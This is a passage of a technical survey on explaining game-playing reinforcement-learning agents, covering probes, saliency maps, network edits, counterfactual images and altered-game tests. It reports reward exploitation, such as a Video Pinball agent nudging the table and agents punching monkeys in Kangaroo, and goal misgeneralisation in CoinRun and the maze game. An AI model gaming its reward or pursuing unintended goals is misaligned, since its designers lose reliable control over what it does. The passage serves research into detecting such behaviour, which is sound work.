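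Analysts can also weight each step by its importance score, so that a mismatch counts for more when a mistake would do more harm. Another option is to use the rules to choose actions in the game itself, because one wrong action may lead to situations that the agent never met, and fidelity on the agent's own recordings doesn't cover those.

Even perfect fidelity would not show that an agent uses the conditions in the rules. In the matched T-shaped mazes of Déletang and colleagues, the rule "turn towards the pill" predicted about 99% of agent A's turns, although the agent was using the floor to decide which way to turn.

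### The ForageWorld study

Simmons-Edler and colleagues combined several of these methods with measurements of the network's internal activity. Their game takes place on a grid of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent sees only the 9 by 11 around it. Each game has a new map. Cows provide food and appear around fixed points, but a patch runs out if the agent eats there too often. Lakes never run dry, and predators appear near the food. The agent must also sleep, which leaves it unable to move. The reward at each step is

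0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent earns 0.5 when all four levels are above half, and 0.2 less for each one that drops below.

The researchers trained agents with PPO for 3 billion steps each. The network had a recurrent layer of 512 units, similar in purpose to an LSTM, and about 6.5 million weights in all. In the main experiments, it was also trained to predict its position relative to where it started. All the behavioural analyses used new maps and fixed weights.

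At the start of a game, the agents explored in widening loops around their starting point. Later they returned to food patches by direct routes, though they continued to explore. The researchers note that the paths look like the search paths of ants and bees, but they base this comparison on appearance. Agents without a recurrent layer often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, which is good evidence that the task requires memory.

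A clustering program used step size and turning angle over windows of seven steps to sort movement into short-range, mid-range and long-range types. Short-range movement tended to occur near food, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. To see whether the agents relied on fighting, the researchers trained others that could not harm predators. These survived about as long and moved similarly, so avoiding predators seems to matter more than killing them.

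The strategy also changed during training. Early on, agents stayed near the starting point for long periods. Around 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel further and make more tools. However, the paper's baseline settings list pruning, which removes the network's weakest connections, at step 20,000. If the agents in this analysis were pruned then, the pruning may have contributed to the change.

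The most detailed behavioural evidence concerns which food patch an agent returned to. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the odds of a choice from several properties at once, to 7,978 observations from five agents:

| Property of the patch | Coefficient | Effect of one unit on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 | × 0.55 |
| Cows seen there | +0.53 | × 1.70 |
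| Error in the agent's predicted position | +0.09 | × 1.10 |
| Predators met there | −0.09 | × 0.91 |
| Previous eating there | −0.08 | × 0.92 |
| Time spent there | −0.06 | × 0.94 |
| Previous drinking there | +0.01 | × 1.01 |

All but the last are statistically distinguishable from zero. The agents mostly returned to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. The other effects are small, and one is uncertain because a caption in the paper describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent longer, but the coefficient is negative.

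The model as a whole predicts these choices only slightly better than chance. Its reported likelihood corresponds to a typical probability of 0.53 for what the agent did, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The researchers defined the moment of choice as 50 steps before the agent ate, so the data exclude trips that ended without a meal.

For the internal measurements, they trained probes, which are small models that estimate a chosen quantity from a network's activity. Each probe used the 512 recurrent values to estimate the agent's position a given number of steps in the past or future. The probes were trained on the first 75% of each game and tested on the rest. The probes beat a baseline built from the agent's average movement for up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions. They worked for positions relative to the starting point, but not for positions relative to the agent itself.

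Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the direct returns, the choice of patches and the information about future positions as planning-like behaviour, even though PPO is model-free. Without the extra training on position, however, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents did worse on large maps, though not on small ones. The agents' movement patterns hardly changed, so these patterns don't seem to depend on the information the probes decoded.

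The evidence for memory is therefore stronger than the evidence for planning. If a network represents the agent's position and heading, a probe can estimate roughly where the agent will be 50 steps later, even if the agent hasn't chosen a destination. An analyst could compare that probe with one that receives only the current position and recent movement. There would be no reason to infer a plan unless the network's recurrent values predicted the future position better than this simpler input did. Even then, the analyst would have to change the recurrent values and see whether the route changed too.

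### Names chosen after the fact

The main weakness of these descriptions is that analysts usually name a pattern only after seeing it. They can find a story in almost any group of games, and the name can add a motive that the recordings don't contain. Sequeira and colleagues called one of the script's clusters "cautious" because its units stayed still or captured one building and then stopped. The word is fair, because the script compares the strength of the two armies and does nothing if no attack meets its conditions. The researchers also wrote that the trained agent was seemingly trying to avoid the enemy, but there is no script to check that against. The agent's units may have wandered because training had produced no useful response to the situation.

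One remedy is to test whether the description can predict games that weren't used to form it. Omidshafiei and colleagues set aside 20% of the games from a task with three agents and three hills. For each of these games, a small network used only the joint code to predict which of five classes the game belonged to. It was 54% accurate when the classes were based on how far apart the agents finished, and 61% accurate when they were based on total return. Guessing would be 20% accurate if the classes were equally common. The codes therefore retain information about these outcomes, but the model had computed each code from the whole game. Describing an agent from the first half of a new game and predicting the second half would be a harder test, and closer to what people expect of an explanation.

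Another remedy is to run the same analysis on simple scripted players. A random player shows which patterns appear without any strategy, and a script with known rules shows whether the method can recover those rules. For ForageWorld, a useful script would walk in widening loops and then return to the nearest patch where it had seen cows. If its paths and choices of patch looked like the trained agents', the script's rules would be enough to explain those findings.

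Analysts can also have people label the games without knowing which agent or cluster each one came from. The hide-and-seek comparison partly did this, because the labels came from other researchers and the model never received them. In a stricter test, new viewers would match shuffled clips to the list of cluster names. If they did no better than chance, the analyst should drop the names.

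## Saliency maps: which parts of the screen affect the agent's choices

A researcher who has the agent's network and recordings of its play can change part of the picture and see whether the network's output changes. A saliency map overlays the results of many such trials on the game screen, marking the regions where changes affect the output most.

### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues made their maps by blurring small patches of the screen. Their agents played Atari games from a greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels. For each frame, a program does the following:

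1. It runs the network on the original frame and records the output.
2. It blurs a patch around one point and runs the network again.
3. It calculates a saliency score for that point from the difference between the two outputs.
4. It repeats this for every fifth pixel across and down, which makes 256 points, and enlarges the grid of scores to fit the screen.

The blurred frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

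where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades to nothing around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the picture changes only near that point. Covering the patch with a grey square would be simpler, but the square would add edges and a colour that the network might react to.

The saliency score for the policy is

S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

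where uₐ is the network's score for action a on the original frame and u′ₐ is its score on the blurred one. These action scores, called logits, are the numbers that the network converts into probabilities in its last step.

Suppose a Pong network gives scores of 2.0 for up, 0.5 for down and 1.0 for staying still. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so S = ½ (1² + 1² + 0²) = 1. Blurring an empty corner instead changes them to 1.9, 0.5 and 1.1, so S is only 0.01. The map would be bright at the ball and dark in the corner.

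S does not record the direction of a change. In this example, blurring the ball changed the most likely action from "up" to "down", but the map would show only a bright spot. S can also be high when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If blurring a patch raised all three scores by 1, S would be 1.5, but the probabilities would not change because they depend only on the differences between the scores. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores anyway because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

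They also made a separate map for the value function, using half the squared change in the value estimate. A region can matter for predicting reward without affecting the next action, and the two maps often differ.

The program blurs only the current frame. These agents had an LSTM layer, so the network could still use information from earlier frames. A dark region may therefore contain something that the agent uses but has already stored.

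### Gradients and relevance

Gradient methods, also called Jacobian or sensitivity methods, calculate how fast the output would change with a tiny change in each pixel. They are quick, because one backward pass through the network covers the whole screen. However, the changes they consider may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game, and the maps are often hard to read. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output that the network actually gave. It starts with the score of the chosen action and shares it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels:

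Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above, and R is relevance. If a unit with a relevance of 3 receives contributions of 4 and 2 from two units, those units get relevances of 2 and 1.

These methods can give different answers for the same network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied both to agents that played Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The relevance maps were bright on the ball and, late in training, on the gaps that the agent opened at the sides of the wall. The gradient maps were bright around the ball rather than on it, and did not highlight the gaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer the relevance maps because they are clearer and match the game's objects better. But a map that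 matches what people expect is not necessarily more accurate, since the network may not divide the screen into the objects that people see.

### What researchers concluded from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map was bright around the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, including around the ball. They concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent were predictable, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

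The map is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The LSTM layer could have computed the ball's path from earlier frames, and blurring the ball for one frame would then make little difference even to an agent that was tracking it. Testing the agent against an opponent that moved differently would be a better way to check for overfitting.

The researchers also tried to measure how important memory was by shrinking the values in the LSTM's memory by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They point out that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so the effect may not be specific to memory.

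The maps were more directly useful in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers' agents played poorly. They were bright along the corridors and dark on the ghosts that the player must avoid. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. They could confirm this without the map.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance to follow how Breakout agents changed during training. Strong players of this game often dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and scores many points without the paddle. The researchers trained six agents with Q-learning and saved each network 200 times. They then gave all the saved networks the same frames, recorded from a fully trained agent's play, and calculated for each object

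r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

A value of 1 means the object received the frame's average relevance per pixel. An object that covers 1% of the screen and receives 10% of the relevance has a value of 10. Relevance rose first on the ball, before the agents could play well, and a little later on the paddle. It began to rise on the tunnel after 40 to 50 of the 200 stages and levelled off around the 80th.

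Every network received the same frames, so these changes must come from the networks. They coincide with the appearance of tunnel digging, which supports the view that the tunnel came to influence the agents' estimates but does not show that the agents planned to dig. Late in one game without random actions, a trained agent lost the ball while its paddle was partly hidden at the edge of the screen. It kept choosing to move right, which did nothing, and never pressed the button for a new ball.

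In Video Pinball, the agent scored higher than humans by nudging the table instead of using the flippers, staying just within the limit that triggers a tilt. It steered the ball through a pipe on the right four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it to a pipe on the left, where the agent could score indefinitely. The relevance maps were bright on the ball, the pipes and the icons that counted the passes, and dark on the flippers.

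A list of the agent's button presses would be enough to show that it played by nudging. The maps also suggest that the flippers' appearance did not affect its choices. An analyst could test this by erasing the flippers from the screen and checking whether the agent plays the same way. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar with an image classifier whose relevance maps were brightest on a source tag printed on many photographs of horses. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

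### An agent trained on a planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could expose a shortcut by giving agents a known one. They encoded an expert agent's most likely action in a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, then trained new agents to copy the expert. A control group trained in the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. All the agents reached average scores at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

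The maps separated the groups clearly in all three games, because only the agents with informative hints were sensitive to the hint pixels. This is good evidence that the method can find a cue that sits alone in its part of the screen, but most cues in a game are harder to isolate. These agents also learned from the expert's choices rather than from reward, so the experiment does not show how often reinforcement learning produces such shortcuts.

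The researchers also showed 31 students videos of a hint-following agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who correctly chose the control agent as having the more robust strategy rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). When asked what the hint-following agent mainly used, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and 67.7% named the hint pixels afterwards. The maps probably helped, although every student saw them second and judged only one pair of agents.

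### Editing a CoinRun network to test a map

Researchers studying the platform game CoinRun tested their interpretation of a saliency map by editing the network. The player runs and jumps through a landscape seen from the side, with walls, boxes, saws, lava and moving enemies. The only reward is a coin at the far end. Each level is randomly generated, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agent received one small colour image at a time and had no memory, but two squares in the corner of the image indicated its speed.

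The researchers applied attribution, which divides credit for an output among the things that led to it, to a layer in the middle of the network instead of to the pixels. They used integrated gradients, a method that raises the layer's activity from zero to its actual level in small steps and adds up each unit's effect on the value estimate. The layer had 32 channels, each of which responded to some visual pattern anywhere on the screen. The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the channels to a few combinations, and named each combination by looking at the pieces of screen that activated it most strongly. Some responded mainly to saws, some to coins and some to enemies moving left.

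This helped explain individual mistakes. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a saw, and the agent, which had no memory of it, jumped too far. In another, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved shape in the background resembled a coin.

To test the names, the researchers changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one combination. If "saw" was the right name, the edited agent should run into saws but otherwise play as before. They tested each network on 10,000 levels. The last column gives the original network's results in a version of the game with invisible saws.

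| Cause of failure | Original | Saw combination removed | Left-moving enemy combination removed | Original, saws invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% | 32.20% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% | 0.05% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% | 0.05% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly had the effects that the combinations' names suggested. Enemies can turn round, which may explain why the second edit also led to more collisions with enemies moving right. These results are much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because they show that the network needs these combinations to avoid particular dangers. But removing the saw combination caused far fewer failures than making the saws invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. The edits also don't show whether the agent heads for the coin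 or for the end of the level. Finding that out would require testing the agent in a game with the coin moved.

The method worked less well for agents trained on few levels. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones, and their combinations often responded to irrelevant parts of the background. Two of the researchers judged between 4% and 53% of these agents' combinations to be interpretable, compared with 70% to 96% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. If the pattern holds, the method works less well for agents that have memorised their levels, whose success most needs explaining.

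### Generated screens that should change the action

A program can generate a counterfactual image instead of marking a region of the screen. This image is the current screen, changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, suppose Pac-Man turns away from a pill on the right. If the image generated for "go right" lacks a ghost that is nearby on the real screen, the ghost may be the reason Pac-Man turned away.

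*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) produces such images with two networks, a generator and a discriminator, trained against each other. They train on screens from the agent's play, sorted by the action the agent chose. The generator receives a screen and a target action, and redraws the screen. The discriminator learns to distinguish real screens from generated ones and to predict which action goes with each. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and matches to the target action. It must also be able to turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

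The researchers checked the images by feeding them to the agents. Depending on the agent, 46% to 70% of the images produced the target action, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method. So for some agents, about half the images failed to show a change that would make the agent choose that action. The test was also slightly artificial, because these agents normally receive four successive frames and the generator draws only one. The researchers fed in four copies of that frame, which removes any sign of motion.

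In the user study, people examined three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards: one for normal play, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. They saw five screens from each agent's play and chose the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. The average score out of 3 was 0.80 for people who saw only the screens, 1.18 with images from the earlier method and 1.65 with images from the new method. Huber and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of saliency maps, in which people did no better with the maps than with the screens alone.

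However, people who saw counterfactual images did no better than those who hadn't at choosing which agent should play for a particular goal, such as scoring points or surviving. They were also no more satisfied with what they had been shown, and some complained about visual errors in the images. The scoring of the first task assumes that each agent learned to focus on the object its reward emphasised, which is plausible here but not guaranteed.

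### Testing the claims with altered games

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour, 46 claims in all. In every claim, the researchers took a bright region to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

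One of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. The researchers who made this claim placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual path, and the agent ignored the pellet and repeated its moves from training.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, based on maps of agents playing Breakout and Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. They used perturbation maps, Jacobian maps and object maps. An object map is made by painting over a whole object with the background colour and measuring the change in output.

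They used a version of the games that let them change the underlying state, such as an enemy's position, and then drew the screen as usual. The game would never produce a screen with a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may not reflect anything that happens in play.

| Claim suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels | Moved the bricks sideways, in some tests with the ball and paddle too | Saliency on the tunnel depended on its location |
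| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomised, fixed or counted down the score | The agent's reward changed, but saliency on the score stayed much the same |
| The Amidar agent identifies enemies that are close | Moved enemies nearer or further away | Saliency on the enemies hardly changed |

In Breakout, saliency on the tunnel became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not preserve it. If the agent could recognise tunnels in general, saliency should have stayed on the tunnel wherever it was, so these results count against that ability. The agent may still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually digs them.

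In Amidar, the score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Changing the score affected play, usually by making the agent die earlier, so the score did influence the network, as the maps suggested. But the maps could not show how. The agent might have used the score to track how far through its routine it was, or unfamiliar numbers might have disrupted the network. Saliency was also a poor guide to how much each change harmed play. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for object maps and from −0.10 to −0.02 for perturbation maps.

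The claim about nearby enemies came from watching the maps, which seemed to brighten as an enemy approached. In 1,000 recorded frames, object maps showed no consistent relationship between saliency and distance for the five enemies. In perturbation maps, closer enemies were somewhat brighter, with weak correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations weakened to between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varied during play, such as the agent's location, may have produced the original pattern.

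The tests supported none of the three claims as originally stated. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't explain it on their own. They studied one agent per game, so their results don't show how often such claims fail. Their tests also measured saliency more than skill. An agent could avoid nearby enemies even if the saliency of those enemies didn't vary with distance. A direct test would be to place an enemy in the agent's path and see whether the agent turns.

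### Why a bright region is not an explanation

Blurring one patch can remove several pieces of information at once. A patch around an enemy shows the enemy's position, type and direction of movement, and perhaps the wall beside it, and the network might use any of these. In Pong, a bright spot on the opponent's paddle could mean that the agent is aiming away from the opponent, or that it uses the paddle to work out where the ball is, as some Pong agents do.

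Dark regions can mislead too. Suppose an agent jumps whenever it detects a saw or the saw's shadow. When both are on the screen, blurring one leaves the other visible, so the agent still jumps and both patches are dark on the map. A method that alters one patch at a time can't detect that the agent depends on both.

When two objects always appear together, a network can also divide its response between them in ways that don't affect its play. Coins and long walls both occur at the end of CoinRun levels. If a network's value estimate should rise by 2% there, it could add 1% for each object, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. With the second split, the network would appear to treat walls as a bad sign, although both splits give the same estimate whenever both objects are in view.

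Saliency maps are still a good way to decide what to test. In the T-shaped maze of Déletang and colleagues, someone had to suspect that the floor mattered before testing it. A saliency map of agent A would probably have highlighted the floor, and the researchers could then have changed the floor to find out what information the agent got from it.

### A console whose workings are known

Attribution methods remain hard to judge, partly because nobody knows the right answer for a trained network. Planting a cue provides a known answer, but only for a simple, isolated cue. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) offer a more complicated system with known workings, the Atari 2600 console itself. They rebuilt the console in software so that gradients can pass through it, from the joystick and the game's program code to the pixels on the screen. On all 64 games they tested,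 the contents of memory and every pixel exactly matched those of an established emulator.

Discrete choices made by a computer normally have no useful gradient. If a game rounds a position to a whole column of pixels, a tiny change in the joystick signal leaves the column the same, so the gradient is zero. Maier and colleagues use the exact result to run the game and a smooth approximation to calculate gradients.

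They demonstrated the problem in Space Invaders. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but an ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero everywhere, so a map based on it would have wrongly shown the joystick as having no effect. When they used a smooth approximation of the cannon's position, the entire gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. The method also recovered the controls correctly, giving 35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down.

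Because the wiring is known, this proves that a gradient map can be completely blank where a strong influence exists. Maier and colleagues have not yet used the console to rank attribution methods, and their gradients describe the console rather than an agent that plays on it. If a neural network were connected to the console, the network's workings would still be unknown. With a hand-written player whose rules are known, researchers could check a map of the player's choices as well as of the game.

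## Changing the game or the opponent to test an explanation

A saliency map can suggest that an object matters to an agent, and changing the game can test whether it does. Two explanations may predict the same actions in the training game, so the tester builds a variant of the game in which their predictions differ. Atrey and colleagues built variants of this kind by altering Atari scenes.

Suppose two explanations both assign a probability of 0.95 to each move an agent makes in the training game. Each observed move multiplies the odds between the explanations by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so even a million recorded games don't change the odds. If the first explanation assigns 0.95 to the agent's move in a variant of the game and the second assigns 0.05, observing that move multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 19.

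### The opponent's paddle in Pong

An agent that returns every ball in Pong could be following the ball or the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose choices people can read. These agents receive a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two of them, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers found that the tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

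This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. From 100,000 frames of random play, Delfosse and colleagues calculated a Pearson correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The typical error in estimating the ball's height from the paddle's is therefore √(1 − 0.996²) = 0.09 times the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball spent equal time at every height of a court 156 pixels high, the error would be about 4 pixels, a quarter of the height of the agent's own paddle. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

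They tested this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both their readable agents and ordinary networks that play from the screen then played no better than random. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing.

Hiding the opponent also produces a screen that the agent has never seen. A second variant avoids this by leaving the opponent visible but stopping its paddle whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. If the ball will arrive at a height of 120 pixels and the opponent's paddle has stopped at 60, an agent that follows the ball will move to 120 and return it, while one that follows the opponent will move to 60 and miss.

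*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents trained with six algorithms on this variant. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Algorithm | Normal Pong | Opponent stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The first four are forms of Q-learning, and the last two also train a policy directly. Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's small drop is within measurement uncertainty, so that agent probably doesn't depend on the opponent's paddle in the same way. Its result also shows that a network playing from the screen can play this variant well.

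The scores show that the other agents missed the ball, but not where they moved instead. Recording the height of the agent's paddle would be a more precise test, because an agent that relies on the shortcut should end up with its paddle level with the stopped opponent.

### Simplified Atari games

The Pong test was part of a larger study in which Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variants of 17 Atari games. Most of the variants were meant to be easier than the originals. They made the variants by changing values in the console's memory during play. The agents had trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames each.

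To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated

change = [(V − Rᵥ) − (O − Rₒ)] / |O − Rₒ|

where O and V are the agent's scores in the original and the variant, and Rₒ and Rᵥ are the scores of a random player in each. A result of −100% means the agent has dropped to the level of random play. In Pong, a random player scores about −20.7. If it scores the same in the variant with the stopping opponent, PPO's change is (5.7 − 38.7)/38.7, or −85%.

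IMPALA lost more than 50% on 10 of the 15 games chosen for comparison with people, and the other algorithms that play from the screen generally lost more. These are some of the scores behind the percentages:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player recoloured | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
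| Space Invaders: shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

To check that the variants were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people who were not professional players. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played the variant for 15. Scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. The Bank Heist variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player, so it is not obviously simpler, and the Ms. Pac-Man variant has a new maze.

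Everyone played the variant last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The human scores are still good evidence that most of these variants are playable and not much harder than the originals. They don't show that an agent trained on one exact game should adapt as people do, since people start the game already able to recognise a boxer whatever colour his shorts are.

A lower score in a changed game shows only that the agent depended on something that changed, so Blüml and colleagues' conclusion that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts is too broad. In Space Invaders, the DQN agent lost almost 90% of its score when the shields moved three pixels, so its play depended heavily on their exact position. But the drop in Kangaroo has a simpler explanation. The player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but according to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys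 on the bottom floor earns more points. The variant removed the monkeys, so agents that had learned to punch them could no longer score that way. Those agents had followed the reward correctly, even though it favoured a different strategy from the one the game's story suggests.

The study also included agents that receive information about objects instead of the full image. Recolouring had little effect on them, as expected if colour is not part of their input. The readable decision-tree agents did best, losing about 20% overall and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to how the games worked still caused large drops in the object-based agents' performance. A list of objects can remove misleading colours, but in Pong it still contains the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues' first agents received such a list and learned the shortcut from it.

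### Control variants

The most serious objection to these tests is that any unfamiliar change may break an agent, whatever cue it uses. If so, we can't conclude from the failure in Pong that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. To address this, researchers can also test the agent on a control variant, which changes the game about as much but leaves the suspected cue intact. If the agent plays well in the control but fails when the cue changes, unfamiliarity alone can't explain the failure.

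Two pairs of variants from Blüml and colleagues can serve as controls, though they presented none of their variants that way. In Amidar, one variant replaces the player's figure with a paint roller and another replaces the enemies with pigs. In Breakout, one variant recolours the blocks and another recolours the paddle and ball.

| Variant | PPO | i-DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, original | 1,052 | 666 | 1,215 |
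| Amidar, new player figure | 271 | 529 | 205 |
| Amidar, new enemy figures | 1,313 | 70 | 1,122 |
| Breakout, original | 391 | 259 | 303 |
| Breakout, blocks recoloured | 413 | 103 | 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | 4 | 8 | 76 |

The PPO agent played Breakout just as well after the blocks changed colour, even though the blocks cover far more of the screen than the paddle and ball do. This rules out the explanation that any colour change makes the agent fail. Its play must depend on how the paddle, the ball or both look.

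Amidar provides stronger evidence because two agents show opposite patterns. PPO did badly with the new player figure and well with the new enemies, while i-DQN lost little performance with the new player figure and almost all of it with the new enemies. If one variant were simply stranger than the other, it should have harmed both agents more, so the difference must come from what each agent learned.

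One control for the Pong test could be to change the shade of the opponent's paddle or move it a few pixels back, while still having it follow the ball. An agent that relies on the paddle's vertical position should still play well after either change, but fail when the paddle stops moving. Nobody can make one variant exactly as unfamiliar to the agent as another, so several controls are better than one.

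Researchers can also keep the variant and change the agent. Delfosse and colleagues trained some of their readable agents without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents could play both normal Pong and the version with an invisible opponent, so hiding the opponent doesn't make the game unplayable. This doesn't answer the objection about unfamiliarity, though, because these agents receive the same kind of input in both versions. A better comparison is an agent that sees the opponent but has learned to follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded some agents for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and report that these did not rely on the opponent.

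### Moving the coin in CoinRun

An agent that follows the wrong cue should make a predictable mistake, but one that is confused by a strange screen might make any mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin in CoinRun to find out whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the level, which editing its network could not show.

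Researchers trained agents with PPO on randomly generated levels in which the coin, worth 10 points, was always next to the wall at the right end. They then placed the coin at a random point that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps the skills it learned but uses them to pursue something other than the reward, as this one did. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything useful. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck on a level with the coin at the end, and goal misgeneralisation when it missed a randomly placed coin and reached the end anyway.

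An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than this baseline. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, although they usually ran past it.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it, even though a player that always ran to the end would still earn about 98% of the available reward. Its reward curve would look almost the same as that of a player that went for the coin. More variation helped further.

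Varying the goal's position was less effective in a maze game. Agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents improved as the region grew, but kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

The agent runs to the end, but it might get there by moving right or by heading for the wall beside the coin. To distinguish these explanations, Langosco and colleagues used a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

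The value function responded to a different cue. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. A saliency map of this agent's value estimates could therefore have correctly highlighted the wall and still misled anyone using it to explain the agent's movements.

The word "goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains a representation of the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues offer a definition that makes this precise. For a recorded path τ, they compare p_agent(τ), the probability of the path if the player is pursuing some reward, with p_device(τ), its probability if the player is following an arbitrary rule. Each is an average over many possible rewards or rules:

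p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × P(d)

where R is a possible reward and d a possible rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the real reward but p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average. In a small grid, the researchers calculated both for a path that went to the goal's old location. The probability that the player was pursuing a goal came out above 99.9%. For a player that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, it was 7%. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

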